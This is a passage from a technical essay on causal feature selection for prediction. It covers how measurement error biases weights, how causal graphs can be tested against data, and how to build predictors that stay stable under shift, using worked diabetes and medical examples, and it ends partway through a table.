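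The distribution of Y given T is the same in all these domains, but the distribution of Y given W changes. The best weight for W is 0.94 where T's variance is 4, and 0.5 where the instrument is worse. When T's mean moves, 0.8 is still the best weight, but the intercept is wrong by 1.

If the instrument is fairly reliable, only a large shift in T does much harm. At a reliability of 0.5, moving T's mean by 2 adds as much to the error as moving it by 5 does here.

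### Noise makes other features look like causes

Suppose a nurse takes a second, equally precise reading of T. The reading causes nothing, but a regression on both readings gives each a weight of 0.44, and the error falls from 1.2 to 1.11. The second reading also makes the predictor more robust, reducing the error after a shift of 5 in T's mean from 2.2 to 1.42. It is a useful feature, but we can't infer from its weight what causes Y.

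An indirect cause can look like a parent for the same reason. In the earlier example, diet affects diabetes only through body weight. Let Z be such an indirect cause, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with T. If the data contained T, Z would get a weight of zero. With W in place of T, W gets a weight of 0.75 and Z gets 0.125. Adjusting for W removes only 80% of the association between Z and Y, a share equal to the reliability ratio. *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* derives the same rule for genetic studies, and notes that adjustment still removes the whole association when a variable is merely recorded in different units.

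More data makes this mistake more likely. In a standard test at the 5% level, the false link between Z and Y would be significant in about 30% of samples of 200 people and 90% of samples of 1,000. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, prove that the rate approaches 100% as the sample grows. They also give an example in which a feature has a real effect, but its estimated effect in the regression is almost always significant with the wrong sign.

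Early analyses of Head Start, an American preschool programme, suggested that children in its summer version did worse on a test than similar children who had not attended. The analyses controlled for socioeconomic status, but their measure of it contained error. According to Brunner and Austin, later analyses that allowed for this error ruled out any harm.

Measurement errors can also be correlated. Brunner and Austin describe people who exaggerate how much they exercise and under-report how many snacks they eat. Their formula implies that such errors can make exercise and snacking look related even when they aren't. This is a reason to be more suspicious of a list of causal features drawn from a single questionnaire.

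Discovery algorithms have the same problem. PC removes the link between diet and diabetes only if holding weight fixed makes them independent, and holding a noisy measurement of weight fixed doesn't make them independent. Scheines and Ramsey showed that algorithms of this kind are sensitive to measurement error. ICP can also fail, because the noisy measurements of the true parents may not form an invariant set.

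Measurement error can even reverse the apparent direction of causation. In an example from *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018), exercise burns calories, which leads to weight loss, but calorie burning is measured poorly. Once weight loss is held fixed, the recorded calories may seem unrelated to exercise, and a researcher could conclude that weight loss causes the burning of calories. Someone predicting calories burned would then mistake weight loss, an effect, for a cause.

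*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) tested the effect of measurement error on simulated linear data with ten variables. Extreme error raised PC's average number of wrong arrows from 12.4 to 19.2. For DAGMA, a continuous optimisation method like NOTEARS, the average rose from 1.2 to 20.7, close to the 23.1 of a random graph. Mild error did little harm to DAGMA and similar methods.

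Comparing a causal graph with the data doesn't reliably show whether the causes were measured well. Cole and Preacher (2014), in *Manifest Variable Path Analysis*, warn that even a little measurement error can make a valid model look invalid, and that a lot can prevent researchers from rejecting an invalid one.

Some newer algorithms include measurement error in their models. *RECLAIM* (2026) presents one that also allows for feedback loops and uses data from interventions. Of the three earlier methods it was compared with, two ignore measurement error, and the third can't handle loops or interventions. Yang, Nafea and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Models with Unobserved Variables and Measurement Error*, allow for both measurement error and hidden confounders, because ignoring either can produce false links.

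### A noisy cause makes effects more attractive

Machlanski and colleagues point out that a cause may be of little use to a predictor if its readings are mostly noise, while a clearly recorded effect of the target can still predict well. For example, a predictor can use both the cause and the effect from the earlier examples, $C = cY + \eta$, with $c = 1$ in training. With perfect readings of the cause, the cause and C each had a weight of 0.5. If those readings have a reliability of 0.5, their weight falls to 0.2 and the weight on C rises to 0.6.

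The noise therefore makes the all-feature predictor rely more on the feature that can fail, but it harms the causal predictor even more. With a reliability of 0.5, the causal predictor does better only when $c$ falls below 0.28, compared with 0.38 for perfect readings. So the all-feature predictor can do better on real data because the causes were badly measured, even if every causal label is right.

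### When the instrument differs between settings

In medicine, the way variables are measured often changes when a model moves from research to practice. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) note in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* that studies often average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while busy clinics depart from the protocol.

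They simulated 432 combinations of measurement in the training and new settings, and scored the models mainly by their c-statistic and calibration slope. The c-statistic is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person with the disease than to a random person without it. The calibration slope is 1 if predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, below 1 if they are too extreme, and above 1 if they are too close to the average.

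The table gives the results for models with one feature and purely random error, averaged over several levels of noise.

| Readings in the new setting | c-statistic in training | c-statistic in new setting | Calibration slope in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Equally precise | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| More precise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.11 |

Measurement error does not harm calibration if it is the same in training and in use, and the people are similar too. If a feature is measured more accurately in use than in training, the model ranks people better, but its predicted risks are too close to the average because it learned a weight suited to noisier measurements. These tests are severe, with reliabilities from 0.8 down to 0.2, and the effects were smaller when the model had a second feature whose measurement did not change.

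Using a model can change how doctors measure its inputs. Luijken and colleagues suggest that doctors who know a model uses body weight may weigh the patients they are worried about and accept the weights that other patients report. The measurement error then depends on the outcome. In a simulation where people with the disease were measured more precisely in the new setting, the c-statistic rose from 0.71 to 0.73, but the calibration slope was 1.29.

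*Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models* (Luijken, Wynants and colleagues, 2020) reports how much such changes matter with real patients. The researchers trained and tested models on the same people and changed only how one feature was measured. The largest effect was in a model that predicts whether a pregnancy is developing in the womb. When it was trained on hormone levels in blood and applied to levels in urine, its calibration slope was 0.50 and its c-statistic fell by 0.08. The slope is uncertain (95% interval 0.22 to 0.91) because the dataset included only 75 women. Switching between two laboratory kits for blood made almost no difference.

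A larger dataset covered 5,914 women with ovarian masses. The model's inputs included the diameter of a tumour's solid part, capped at 50 mm. Leaving out the cap lowered the calibration slope to 0.71 but reduced the c-statistic by less than 0.01. In a third dataset, the model's inputs included bowel cancer in patients' closest relatives and in more distant ones. When only the closest relatives were counted, the true odds of carrying a mutation were about 1.5 times the predicted odds.

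These switches show that a seemingly minor difference in definition can matter more than a new laboratory kit. They were made deliberately, so they don't show how often hospitals make such changes.

The type of measurement error determines whether a model's ranking of patients or its predicted risks get worse. *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability* (Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) studied D-dimer, a substance in the blood that doctors measure when they suspect a clot. Noisier readings make the model worse at ranking patients by risk. If the instrument reads too high by the same amount for everyone, the ranking stays the same but the predicted risks are wrong.

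*Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* reports that studies measured D-dimer by different methods and that its regression coefficient varied substantially between studies. An analyst who saw only the coefficients might decide that D-dimer has no stable relation to the disease and drop it, even though a standard test might have removed the variation.

Doctors also decide which patients to measure. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) considers a feature that is recorded only for some patients, depending on their characteristics or disease. A model without that feature can lose invariance because it omits a relevant variable, even if doctors perfectly measure every feature it includes.

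### Correcting the weight

Dividing the weight of 0.8 by the reliability ratio gives 1, the true effect of T. That weight is right for someone who will have T when making predictions, but most users will have only W. Luijken and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that correcting the weights can widen the mismatch between settings. According to *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024), researchers who study measurement error have largely avoided prediction, and some of those who do address it assume error-free features at prediction time, which changes the task.

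The best weight for W depends on how T is distributed in the new domain. Someone who knows the instrument's error variance can estimate that weight from new readings, without any data on outcomes. Subtracting the error variance, 0.25, from the variance of W gives the variance of T, and dividing this by the variance of W gives the new reliability ratio $\lambda$. The prediction is then $\mu + \lambda(W - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average of the new readings. The table compares this method with the two fixed weights.

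| Change in the new domain | Weight 0.8 from training | Weight 1, the true effect of T | Weight and intercept recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| T's variance rises to 4 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| T's mean moves by 5 | 2.20 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Instrument's error variance rises to 1 | 1.68 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| Instrument reads 1 too high | 1.84 | 2.25 | 2.20 |

A weight of 1 gives an error of 1.25 however T changes, because T cancels out of $Y - W$. This error is lower than the training weight's once T's variance exceeds 2.25 or its mean moves by more than 1.12. Recalculating the weight is best when only T changes. But if the instrument changes, both corrections do worse than leaving the predictor unchanged.

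Someone has to check the instrument to find out which kind of change has happened, because new readings alone can't show it. If the variance of W rises from 1.25 to 2, T may be varying more, in which case the weight should be 0.875, or the instrument may have become noisier, in which case the weight should be 0.5.

### Using differences between domains to cancel the noise

Suppose T has variance 1 in one training domain and 4 in another. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen's method, *Causal Dantzig*, can then find the weight of 1 without knowing the error variance, as long as that variance is the same in every domain.

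1. In each domain, average the product of W and Y. The measurement error is unrelated to Y, so the averages are 1 and 4, as they would be for T itself.
2. In each domain, average the square of W. The error adds 0.25 both times, giving 1.25 and 4.25.
3. Divide the difference between the first two averages by the difference between the other two:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{4 - 1}{4.25 - 1.25} = 1.$$

The 0.25 cancels in the subtraction. The influence of a hidden confounder also cancels if its contribution to the covariance between the features and the target's noise is constant across domains. The method allows noise in the recorded target to differ between domains. With several features, matrices replace the averages. In a simulated example with a hidden confounder and 1,000 rows from each of two domains, the method gave a weight of 1.00 to the target's one true parent and weights of −0.04 and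 0.03 to two of the target's effects.

The method assumes that relationships are linear and that domains differ through shifts or extra noise added to the features, never to the target. To identify every weight, it requires each feature to be disturbed directly in at least one domain, which is hard to achieve with many features. If some features are never disturbed in training, the predictor still has the same error distribution in a new domain, provided that only features already disturbed in training change there.

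The method fails if the instruments differ between domains. If the second domain's instrument has an error variance of 1, the calculation becomes $3/3.75 = 0.8$, which brings back the original bias. If T's variance is 1 in both domains and only the instrument differs, the result is $0/0.75 = 0$, so a genuine cause appears to have no effect.

### Checking the instrument

The simplest check is to measure some people twice. If the two errors are independent, the correlation between the readings equals the reliability ratio, which is 0.8 in this example. With 100 people, the 95% interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. Brunner and Austin recommend repeat measurement as the simple remedy in linear regression, because a single reading of each feature doesn't provide enough information to correct the weights.

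Repeat readings don't reveal errors that they share. If half of the error variance comes from something that affects both readings, such as nervousness at the clinic, their correlation is 0.9 and the instrument looks better than it is. People who understate their weight once will probably do so again. Luijken and colleagues (2019) note that heavier people may understate their weight by more, in which case the error isn't classical.

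A validation sample, in which some people are measured with both the usual instrument and a better one, can detect shared errors. The American health survey NHANES, for example, contains both self-reported and professionally measured height and weight. It's better to carry over the error variance to a new domain than the reliability ratio, because the ratio also depends on how much the true values vary. Even the error variance may change with a different device, protocol or staff, so it's safer to repeat the check in the new domain.

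If the new domain will use a different instrument, an analyst can estimate the loss of accuracy beforehand. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) describe how in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*. The analyst states what the model should predict, compares the measurement procedures in the validation data with those expected in practice, and identifies a feature whose measurement will differ. The paper's example is body mass index in a model of the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes. In the linear example with T, the analyst can do the same kind of calculation by putting an error variance of 1 into the formula. This gives 1.68, which the analyst can weigh against the cost of a better instrument.

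### Noisy proxies of what drives the shift

Sometimes the variable behind the differences between domains, such as local prosperity, is known only through a rough proxy. Anchor regression, introduced by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, uses such a driving variable, A, to prepare a predictor for limited shifts. If R is the prediction error, it minimises

$$E[R^2] + k\,E\big[(E[R \mid A])^2\big].$$

The second term penalises any part of the error that A can predict. For linear models, this sum equals the worst expected squared error over all domains in which the mean square of A is at most $1 + k$ times its training value. Setting $k$ to 0 gives ordinary regression, and a value of 5 covers domains where the mean square of A is up to six times its training value.

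Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, prove that a noisy proxy of A gives less protection. If the proxy's reliability is $\rho$, the limit drops from $1 + k$ to $1 + k\rho$. With $k = 5$ and a reliability of 0.4, the predictor is protected against a threefold increase instead of a sixfold one. In the example with T, if A accounts for half of T's variance in training, the method gives W a weight of 0.93 with A itself and 0.89 with the proxy, compared with 0.8 for ordinary regression.

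Raising $k$ to $k/\rho$ would restore the protection, but a single proxy doesn't reveal its own reliability. Two proxies with independent errors solve this problem. If they are $W_1$ and $W_2$, Oberst and colleagues replace the average in the penalty with

$$\frac{E[R W_1]\,E[R W_2]}{E[W_1 W_2]},$$

in which the errors cancel, much as they do when someone compares two readings. If A has several components, such as income and education, both proxies have to reflect all of them. Two proxies that measure only income give no protection against a shift in education.

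Noise in a proxy can also make a predictor rely on the wrong features. In one simulation, one component of A affected the target's causes and another affected its effects, and the proxies measured the second component much less accurately. The effects therefore seemed less sensitive to shifts than they were, and the method with one proxy gave them too much weight. Using two proxies moved weight back to the causes.

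The gains on real data were small. Oberst and colleagues predicted air pollution in five Chinese cities, leaving out one season at a time, with temperature as the proxy during training. In 11 of the 20 tests, the selection procedure chose $k = 0$, which is ordinary regression. In the other nine, the average error fell from 0.537 to 0.531. Using two artificially noisy copies of temperature gave the same error as using one, 0.531, but each copy had a reliability of 0.9, so there was little noise to remove. A version that also used the mean and variance of temperature in the left-out season did slightly better, at 0.525.

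## Testing a list of causes before relying on it

Many mistakes in a list of causes show up in the data, so an analyst can look for them before anyone uses the predictor. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and each can miss mistakes that another would catch.

The earlier chain from weight through diabetes to eye damage shows how. Weight is X, the severity of diabetes is Y and eye damage is C, with $Y = X + \varepsilon$ and $C = Y + \eta$, where X and both noise terms have variance 1. The data come from two domains that differ only in average weight, which is 0 in one and 3 in the other. The correct list of causes of Y contains only X. One analyst reads the chain backwards and lists only C, and another lists both X and C.

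### Testing the independences that the graph implies

In a causal graph, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't influence, once its parents are held fixed. An analyst can write out these independences and test each one. The backward chain implies that weight and eye damage are unrelated among people with equally severe diabetes. That is true, so the list with only C passes. The graph with X and C as separate causes of Y implies that weight and eye damage are unrelated in general. Their correlation within each domain is 0.58, which a test on 30 people would usually detect, so this list fails.

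The second analyst can keep the list by drawing an arrow between X and C. Every pair of variables is then linked, so the graph implies no independences to test.

A realistic graph implies dozens of independences, and the data will contradict some of them even if the graph is right. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, point out that no general test of conditional independence has a reliable false-alarm rate for all kinds of data. Nobody can therefore say in advance how many violations are too many. Their solution is to compare the graph with random ones:

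1. Count how many of the graph's independences the data contradict.
2. Shuffle the variables' names while leaving the arrows in place, and count again. The shuffled graph implies equally many independences, with equally many variables held fixed, so the tests are about as hard.
3. Repeat this many times. If at most 5% of the shuffled graphs have as few violations as the original, the original is significantly better than random.

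The comparison is useful only if shuffling changes what the graph implies. Eulig and colleagues therefore calculate the share of shuffles that give an equivalent graph, and they don't use the test if that share is above 5%. For the three-variable chain, the share is two in six, which is too high to use the test. For the earlier five-variable graph, which also includes diet and inherited risk, it is one in 120, which is below the limit.

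The researchers tried the test on accepted graphs for three real systems: the Sachs proteins, the fuel consumption of cars and a set of cloud services. The data contradicted 8% of the independences implied by the protein graph, 50% for the cars and 22% for the cloud services. A rule that allowed up to 5% would have rejected all three graphs, but each did significantly better than randomly shuffled graphs. The proteins and the cars passed only narrowly, since about 3% of the shuffled graphs did at least as well.

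A list of causes can be better than random and still contain many mistakes. In simulations with non-linear relationships, Eulig and colleagues imitated experts who knew every arrow among some of the variables and guessed the rest. At the 1% level, the average graph failed the test only if the expert knew 60% of the variables or fewer. When the researchers altered individual arrows, the average graph failed only once there were 1.5 times as many mistakes as real arrows. On the real data, at the 5% level, graphs failed with half as many mistakes as arrows. A graph with one reversed arrow at the target would therefore normally pass. LiNGAM's graph of the Sachs proteins passed even though it had slightly more mistakes than the accepted graph has arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have had fewer mistakes.

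### A stricter test from one unusual event

In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) test whether a causal graph is exactly right. They use the fact that a mildly unusual value rarely causes a very unusual one. When a disturbance starts in a known variable, every other variable still follows its normal mechanism, so its value should be unsurprising given the values of its parents. If several of these values are surprising, the graph probably gives those variables the wrong parents.

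Suppose a drug raises one person's weight to 5, five standard deviations above average, and that person's diabetes and eye damage are also 5. In the correct graph, each of these two values is exactly what we would predict from the variable before it. In the backward chain, eye damage has no causes, and a value at least that far from average has a probability of 0.4%. The chain then predicts a diabetes value of about 3.3, and an error of 1.7 or more has a probability of 4%. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such probabilities, gives 0.16%. Data from this one person is therefore enough to reject the backward chain, which no independence test could distinguish from the correct graph.

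The test can detect wrong parents only for variables that the disturbance reached. It also requires that nobody picked the event because it looked strange, since that would make surprising values likely under any graph. It is safer to pick events from records, such as a record that someone received a drug or that a server failed. If the source of the disturbance is unknown, an analyst can still run the test with an upper limit on the number of sources, but using the same event both to find the source and to test the graph would be invalid.

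The light tunnel's graph passed, while the two kinds of test gave different results for PetShop's service map. The map was better than random in every scenario, but Orchard and colleagues rejected it more often than chance would explain. Under high traffic, they rejected it for almost every anomaly.

Eulig and colleagues explain how a service map can be wrong. A heavy workload can slow several services at once, and a service that gets no response from a second may skip its call to a third, which then speeds up. Some of the PetShop arrows that Blöbaum and colleagues counted as false may therefore be real. But the rejections aren't conclusive, because the version of the outlier test used on these data assumes that at most one route connects any two variables. A map with about 40 services and more than 40 arrows probably breaks that assumption.

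### Comparing the fit across domains

To check invariance, an analyst regresses Y on the listed causes in each domain and compares the weights, the intercepts and the spread of the errors. In one version of the test, Peters and colleagues take each domain in turn, fit the regression on all the others, and test whether its errors in the remaining domain are larger than expected by chance. With five domains, a list fails if any p-value is below 1%, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

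The list with only C now fails and the list with X and C passes, so each wrong list passes the check that the other fails. With only C, the slope is 2/3 in both domains, but the intercept is 0 in one and 1 in the other, because heavier people have more severe diabetes than their eye damage suggests. With X and C, both weights are 0.5, the intercept is 0 and the error variance is 0.5 in both domains.

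Eye damage passes this check because its link to diabetes was the same in both domains. Only a domain where that link is different, for instance because damaged eyes are treated with lasers, can show that eye damage doesn't belong on the list. If the coefficient $c$ of the link drops from 1 to 0.8, the weight on X and the error variance both rise from 0.5 to 0.61. A test with 200 people per domain would miss this change more often than not, while one with 1,000 would usually find it. At $c = 0.8$, eye damage still improves predictions because $c$ is well above the break-even value of 0.38, so a large sample can give an early warning.

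Peters and colleagues demonstrate the check on yeast data. One gene's activity varied more in cells where scientists had disabled some other gene than in untouched cells, so an empty list of causes failed. Among cells with similar activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so a list with only that second gene passed.

A wrong list can pass even when every cause is disturbed. In another of their examples, Y has two causes, and the first lowers the second by just enough to cancel its own direct effect on Y. One experiment fixes the first cause at its average, and another fixes the second. Y has the same distribution in both experiments as in undisturbed data, so an empty list of causes passes. The test also misses a hidden confounder that stays the same in every training domain, so a sensitivity analysis is still worth doing after a list passes.

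### Checking whether the answers agree with each other

If an algorithm produced the list, the analyst can rerun the algorithm with some variables left out and check whether the results are consistent. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) argue in *Self-Compatibility* that causal conclusions should be stable across subsets of variables, much as ordinary predictions should be stable across subsets of rows.

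They give an example that fits the diabetes graph. With weight, diabetes and inherited risk in the data, PC correctly draws an arrow from weight to diabetes. If diet replaces inherited risk, and an opposite effect happens to cancel diet's effect on diabetes through weight, then diet and diabetes appear independent. PC therefore draws arrows from both into weight, which would mean that diabetes affects weight. The two results contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. Repeating the analysis on different rows wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the cancellation is present in all of them.

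Faller and colleagues turned such contradictions into a score and tested it on 100 simulated datasets with RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden confounders. Contradictions were common even though the data met all of RCD's assumptions. Graphs with more contradictions tended to have more mistakes, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of arrows. Using the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm gave the better graph, or an equally good one, 72% of the time, compared with about 52% for choosing at random.

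An algorithm can also be consistently wrong. If it ordered variables by a fixed rule, linked every pair and assumed a hidden confounder behind every link, its outputs would never contradict each other. Faller and colleagues have no threshold for how much agreement is enough. *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (2024) proposes another check of this type. As Orchard and colleagues describe it, the method uses graphs learned on subsets of variables to predict how strongly variables from different subsets depend on each other, and large prediction errors suggest a wrong graph.

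Experts usually make separate statements about pairs of variables. *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) presents a way to check whether such statements could all describe the same system. The statements must contain no loops, a cause of a cause must also count as a cause, and two variables with a common cause must count as confounded. Incompatibility is scored as the smallest number of changes that would make the statements meet these rules. In simulations, this score roughly matched the number of errors the researchers had introduced, but it was too high for large or dense graphs.

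The third rule is too strict as stated. In the chain from weight to diabetes to eye damage, weight causes both of the others, so the rule requires diabetes and eye damage to be confounded. They aren't, because weight affects eye damage only through diabetes. An expert who described the chain correctly would therefore get one mistake, the same as an expert who described it backwards, so this test can't detect a consistent misreading of the causal order.

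Jahn and Janzing have a second score for statements that include the size of each effect. It assumes that modelling all the variables together requires less hidden confounding than modelling each pair separately. They used it to rate language models' estimates of the effects among five measures of national development, such as women's schooling and child mortality. Some language models scored worse than random numbers, and Gemma 3B, a very small model, scored highest. The true effects are unknown, so Gemma 3B's result is as much a reason to doubt the score as to trust the model's estimates.

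### Revising the graph with an expert

*Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery* (Ankan and Textor, 2025) describes a way to revise a graph that fails testing, using both data and an expert. Independence tests find pairs of variables that are missing an arrow or have an unnecessary one. The software ranks the missing arrows by how much each would improve the fit, and the expert decides which way each new arrow points. The process then repeats with the revised graph. When the expert got at least two-thirds of the directions right in simulations, this method did better than algorithms that used only data.

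A predictor needs an expert who gets the direction of each arrow right more than two-thirds of the time. At that accuracy, if a revision adds three arrows at the target and the errors are independent, all three directions are right only about 30% of the time.

The procedure can also make a graph pass its tests while leaving the list of causes wrong. The graph with weight (X) and eye damage (C) as separate causes of diabetes fails because weight and eye damage are correlated, so the software prompts the expert to add an arrow between them. Whichever direction the expert chooses, every pair is now linked, so no test can fail, and C stays on the list. An arrow from weight to eye damage would be correct, but the procedure never prompts the expert to check the arrow between eye damage and diabetes.

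*Causal Preference Elicitation* describes a method for choosing which arrows in a causal graph to ask an expert about. It starts with a probability for each possible graph and picks the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most. The expert says whether there is an arrow between two variables and which way it points, and the method allows for wrong answers. When the number of questions was limited, this recovered the directions of effects better on simulated graphs and on protein and gene data. In the example, the data can't settle the direction between diabetes and eye damage, so that would be a natural question to ask.

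### Changing the list on purpose

The last check measures how much a mistake in the list would change the predictor's error in new domains. The analyst trains the predictor on some domains and records its error in others, then drops, adds or swaps one feature, retrains the predictor and records the error again. With 12 features on the list and 13 others available, there are 12 possible drops, 13 additions and 156 swaps, which make 181 new predictors. Anyone with data from several domains can run this check, for example on the 16 tasks that Nastl and Hardt assembled.

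The table gives the mean squared errors of predictors trained on each of the three lists in a domain where average weight is 0. The last column adds a domain in which eye damage no longer depends on diabetes.

| Features used | Training domain | Average weight is 3 | Eye damage unrelated to diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (correct list) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.44 |
| X and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

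If only the second domain were available for testing, dropping eye damage from the list with X and C would double the error, so the analyst would keep it. In the third domain, dropping it reduces the error by a third. Like the invariance test, this check can miss a change that doesn't appear in the domains tested, but it also shows whether a detectable change matters. With $c$ at 0.8, the list with X and C would fail the invariance test given a large enough sample, although its error would be 0.62, compared with 1 for the correct list. Whether to keep eye damage then depends on how much further its link to diabetes could weaken.

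Swaps are most useful for features whose causal role is disputed, such as blood pressure as a predictor of diabetes. If adding blood pressure to the list or removing it hardly changes the error in any held-out domain, the dispute matters little for similar domains. If the error changes a lot, settling the dispute is worth an expert's time, or even a trial.

### Whether repeated revision only fits the graph to the data

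If an analyst revises a graph until it passes every test, passing is little evidence that the graph is correct. The typical published diagram that Tennant and colleagues reviewed had 12 variables and 37 pairs without an arrow. If the diagram were perfect and the analyst ran one independent test at the 5% level for each of those pairs, at least one test would fail 85% of the time. An analyst who kept revising until nothing failed would therefore usually damage a correct graph. Most revisions would add arrows, and each added arrow leaves fewer independences to test, so the graph would become harder to reject without becoming more accurate.

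Eulig and colleagues accept a version of this objection. When an algorithm has used some independences to build a graph, they exclude those independences, and any that follow logically from them, and count only the rest as evidence for the graph. The same should apply to an expert who has seen the test results, so passing the test that prompted a revision shouldn't count as evidence for the revised graph.

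One response is to correct for the number of tests. With 37 tests, lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.14% keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real mistakes harder to find. Another response is to justify and log each change to the arrows, as Ferguson and colleagues' protocol does for the original ones, so that readers can see which arrows came from knowledge and which were added to improve the fit.

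Setting data aside for a final test is a stronger safeguard, but what the test can catch depends on which data are set aside. Randomly chosen rows guard against sampling flukes. They can't expose eye damage as a false cause, because its link to diabetes is the same in those rows as in the rest, though a reserved domain or experiment might. Peters and colleagues note that splitting the data has worked poorly for getting confidence intervals after a search for a graph. Invariant causal prediction doesn't need a split, because its guarantee already accounts for the search.

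The same caution applies to the 181 altered lists. If all of them were equally good and their measured errors varied independently, the best would look about 2.7 standard errors better than average by luck. To find out whether the improvement is real, the analyst needs a domain that played no part in the choice. Setting aside a few domains is easy with data from 50 states, but an analyst with five hospitals who reserves one has only four left for the invariance test, and the reserved hospital may have been the only one where the link from diabetes to eye damage was different.

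## Predicting well when the causal graph is uncertain

An analyst who has run all these tests may still not know which way some arrows point, or which parts of the system will change. The choice isn't limited to trusting a doubtful list of causes or using every feature. In the linear example with $Y = X + \varepsilon$ and $C = cY + \eta$, the list with only the cause X gave the predictor $X$, and the full regression gave $X/2 + C/2$. Averaging the two gives $0.75X + 0.25C$, whose error is

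$$\text{MSE}(c) = \frac{(1-c)^2 + (4-c)^2 + 1}{16}.$$

| Predictor | $c = 1$ (training) | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0$ | $c = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $0.75X + 0.25C$ | 0.625 | 0.844 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| $0.5X + 0.5C$ | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

As $c$ falls, the full regression stops doing better than X alone at 0.38, and the compromise does at 0.21. If $c$ stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the worst error is 0.844 for the compromise, 0.875 for the full regression and 1 for X alone. The best weights for that range are 0.8 for X and 0.4 for C, with a worst error of 0.8.

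Choosing such weights requires knowing which features can change and by how much. That knowledge can come from a complete causal graph, a partial one, or several training domains without a graph.

### Known graph, unknown shifts

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) proposes graph surgery, a method for analysts who can draw the whole causal graph and mark the mechanisms that may change, but can't predict how. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer. Doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, but how often they do so varies between hospitals.

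An ordinary model treats aspirin as a sign of smoking, and this goes wrong when prescribing habits change. Dropping aspirin from the model doesn't help, because aspirin affects chest pain, so the link between pain and cancer also depends on who takes it. The only invariant set of features is the empty one. Graph surgery gets around this as follows:

1. The analyst marks the variables whose mechanisms may change, in this case aspirin use.
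2. The method deletes every arrow into those variables, as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside. Aspirin then carries no information about smoking, but it still relieves pain.
3. An existing algorithm checks whether the training data are enough to calculate predictions in the altered graph.
4. If several sets of the remaining features allow this, the method picks the set with the lowest error on held-out training data.

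The resulting predictor is

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{pain}, do(\text{aspirin})) \propto P(\text{cancer}) \, P(\text{pain} \mid \text{cancer}, \text{aspirin}),$$

where $do$ marks the variable set from outside. Suppose 2% of patients have cancer, and that among people on aspirin, chest pain affects half of those with cancer and 5% of those without. Someone on aspirin with chest pain then has a predicted risk of $0.01/(0.01 + 0.049)$, or 17%, whatever the prescribing policy. A list of recorded causes would have been empty here. Surgery can use chest pain, an effect of the target, because the way cancer and aspirin produce pain stays the same.

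Surgery can work even when the target's mechanism changes and no set of features is invariant. It then leaves out $P(\text{cancer})$ and relies only on how likely the pain is with and without cancer. In a simulated linear version of the example, surgery's error stayed almost constant as smoking's effect on cancer changed, while the error of ordinary regression grew quickly. Ordinary regression predicted better near the training domains.

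Adding an extra arrow to the graph is fairly harmless, because it weakens the graph's assumptions. At worst, the method finds a less informative predictor, or none that it can calculate. A missing arrow, a reversed arrow or an unmarked mechanism can do much more harm. Suppose the true chain runs from X through Y to C, but an analyst reads it backwards and marks X as changeable. The analyst would then predict from C alone, and the error would rise from 0.67 to 2.44 when C stopped reflecting Y.

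In their separate paper on shift-stable distributions, Subbaswamy and colleagues rank stable predictors by how precisely they remove unstable links. Choosing a set of features is the least precise method, because dropping a feature also loses its stable links to the target. Surgery is more precise because it removes only the arrows into a changeable variable. The most precise method removes a single arrow by calculating what a feature would have been if it hadn't responded to the target. If C also shared a hidden cause with Y, this corrected version of C could keep the information about that cause. The existing method of this kind assumes linear relationships and requires the analyst to know exactly which arrow is unstable.

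### Which effects are safe to use

A target's "stable blanket", as Kühne and colleagues call it, consists of its parents, the effects that no intervention can reach, and the other causes of those effects. It excludes any effect that people can change directly and any effect downstream of one they can change. For example, web pages can contain a list of keywords that visitors don't see. This list is an unsafe feature for ranking search results, and Google stopped using it after page owners filled it with irrelevant terms.

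In every domain, the stable blanket has the lowest expected error of any predictor that avoids the unsafe features. But people may respond differently to different predictors, so the domain can depend on which predictor is used. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents both when people try to make the predictor as wrong as possible and when they want a higher or lower prediction but weigh it against the burden of changing their features.

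For other goals, predicting from the target's causal parents can work better. In one example, a yes-or-no target has probability 1/2 of being "yes" when its parent is 0 and 1/3 when its parent is 1. A second feature reveals the target when the parent is 1 and is always 0 when the parent is 0.

| Features used | Error if the parent is 0 | Error if the parent is 1 |
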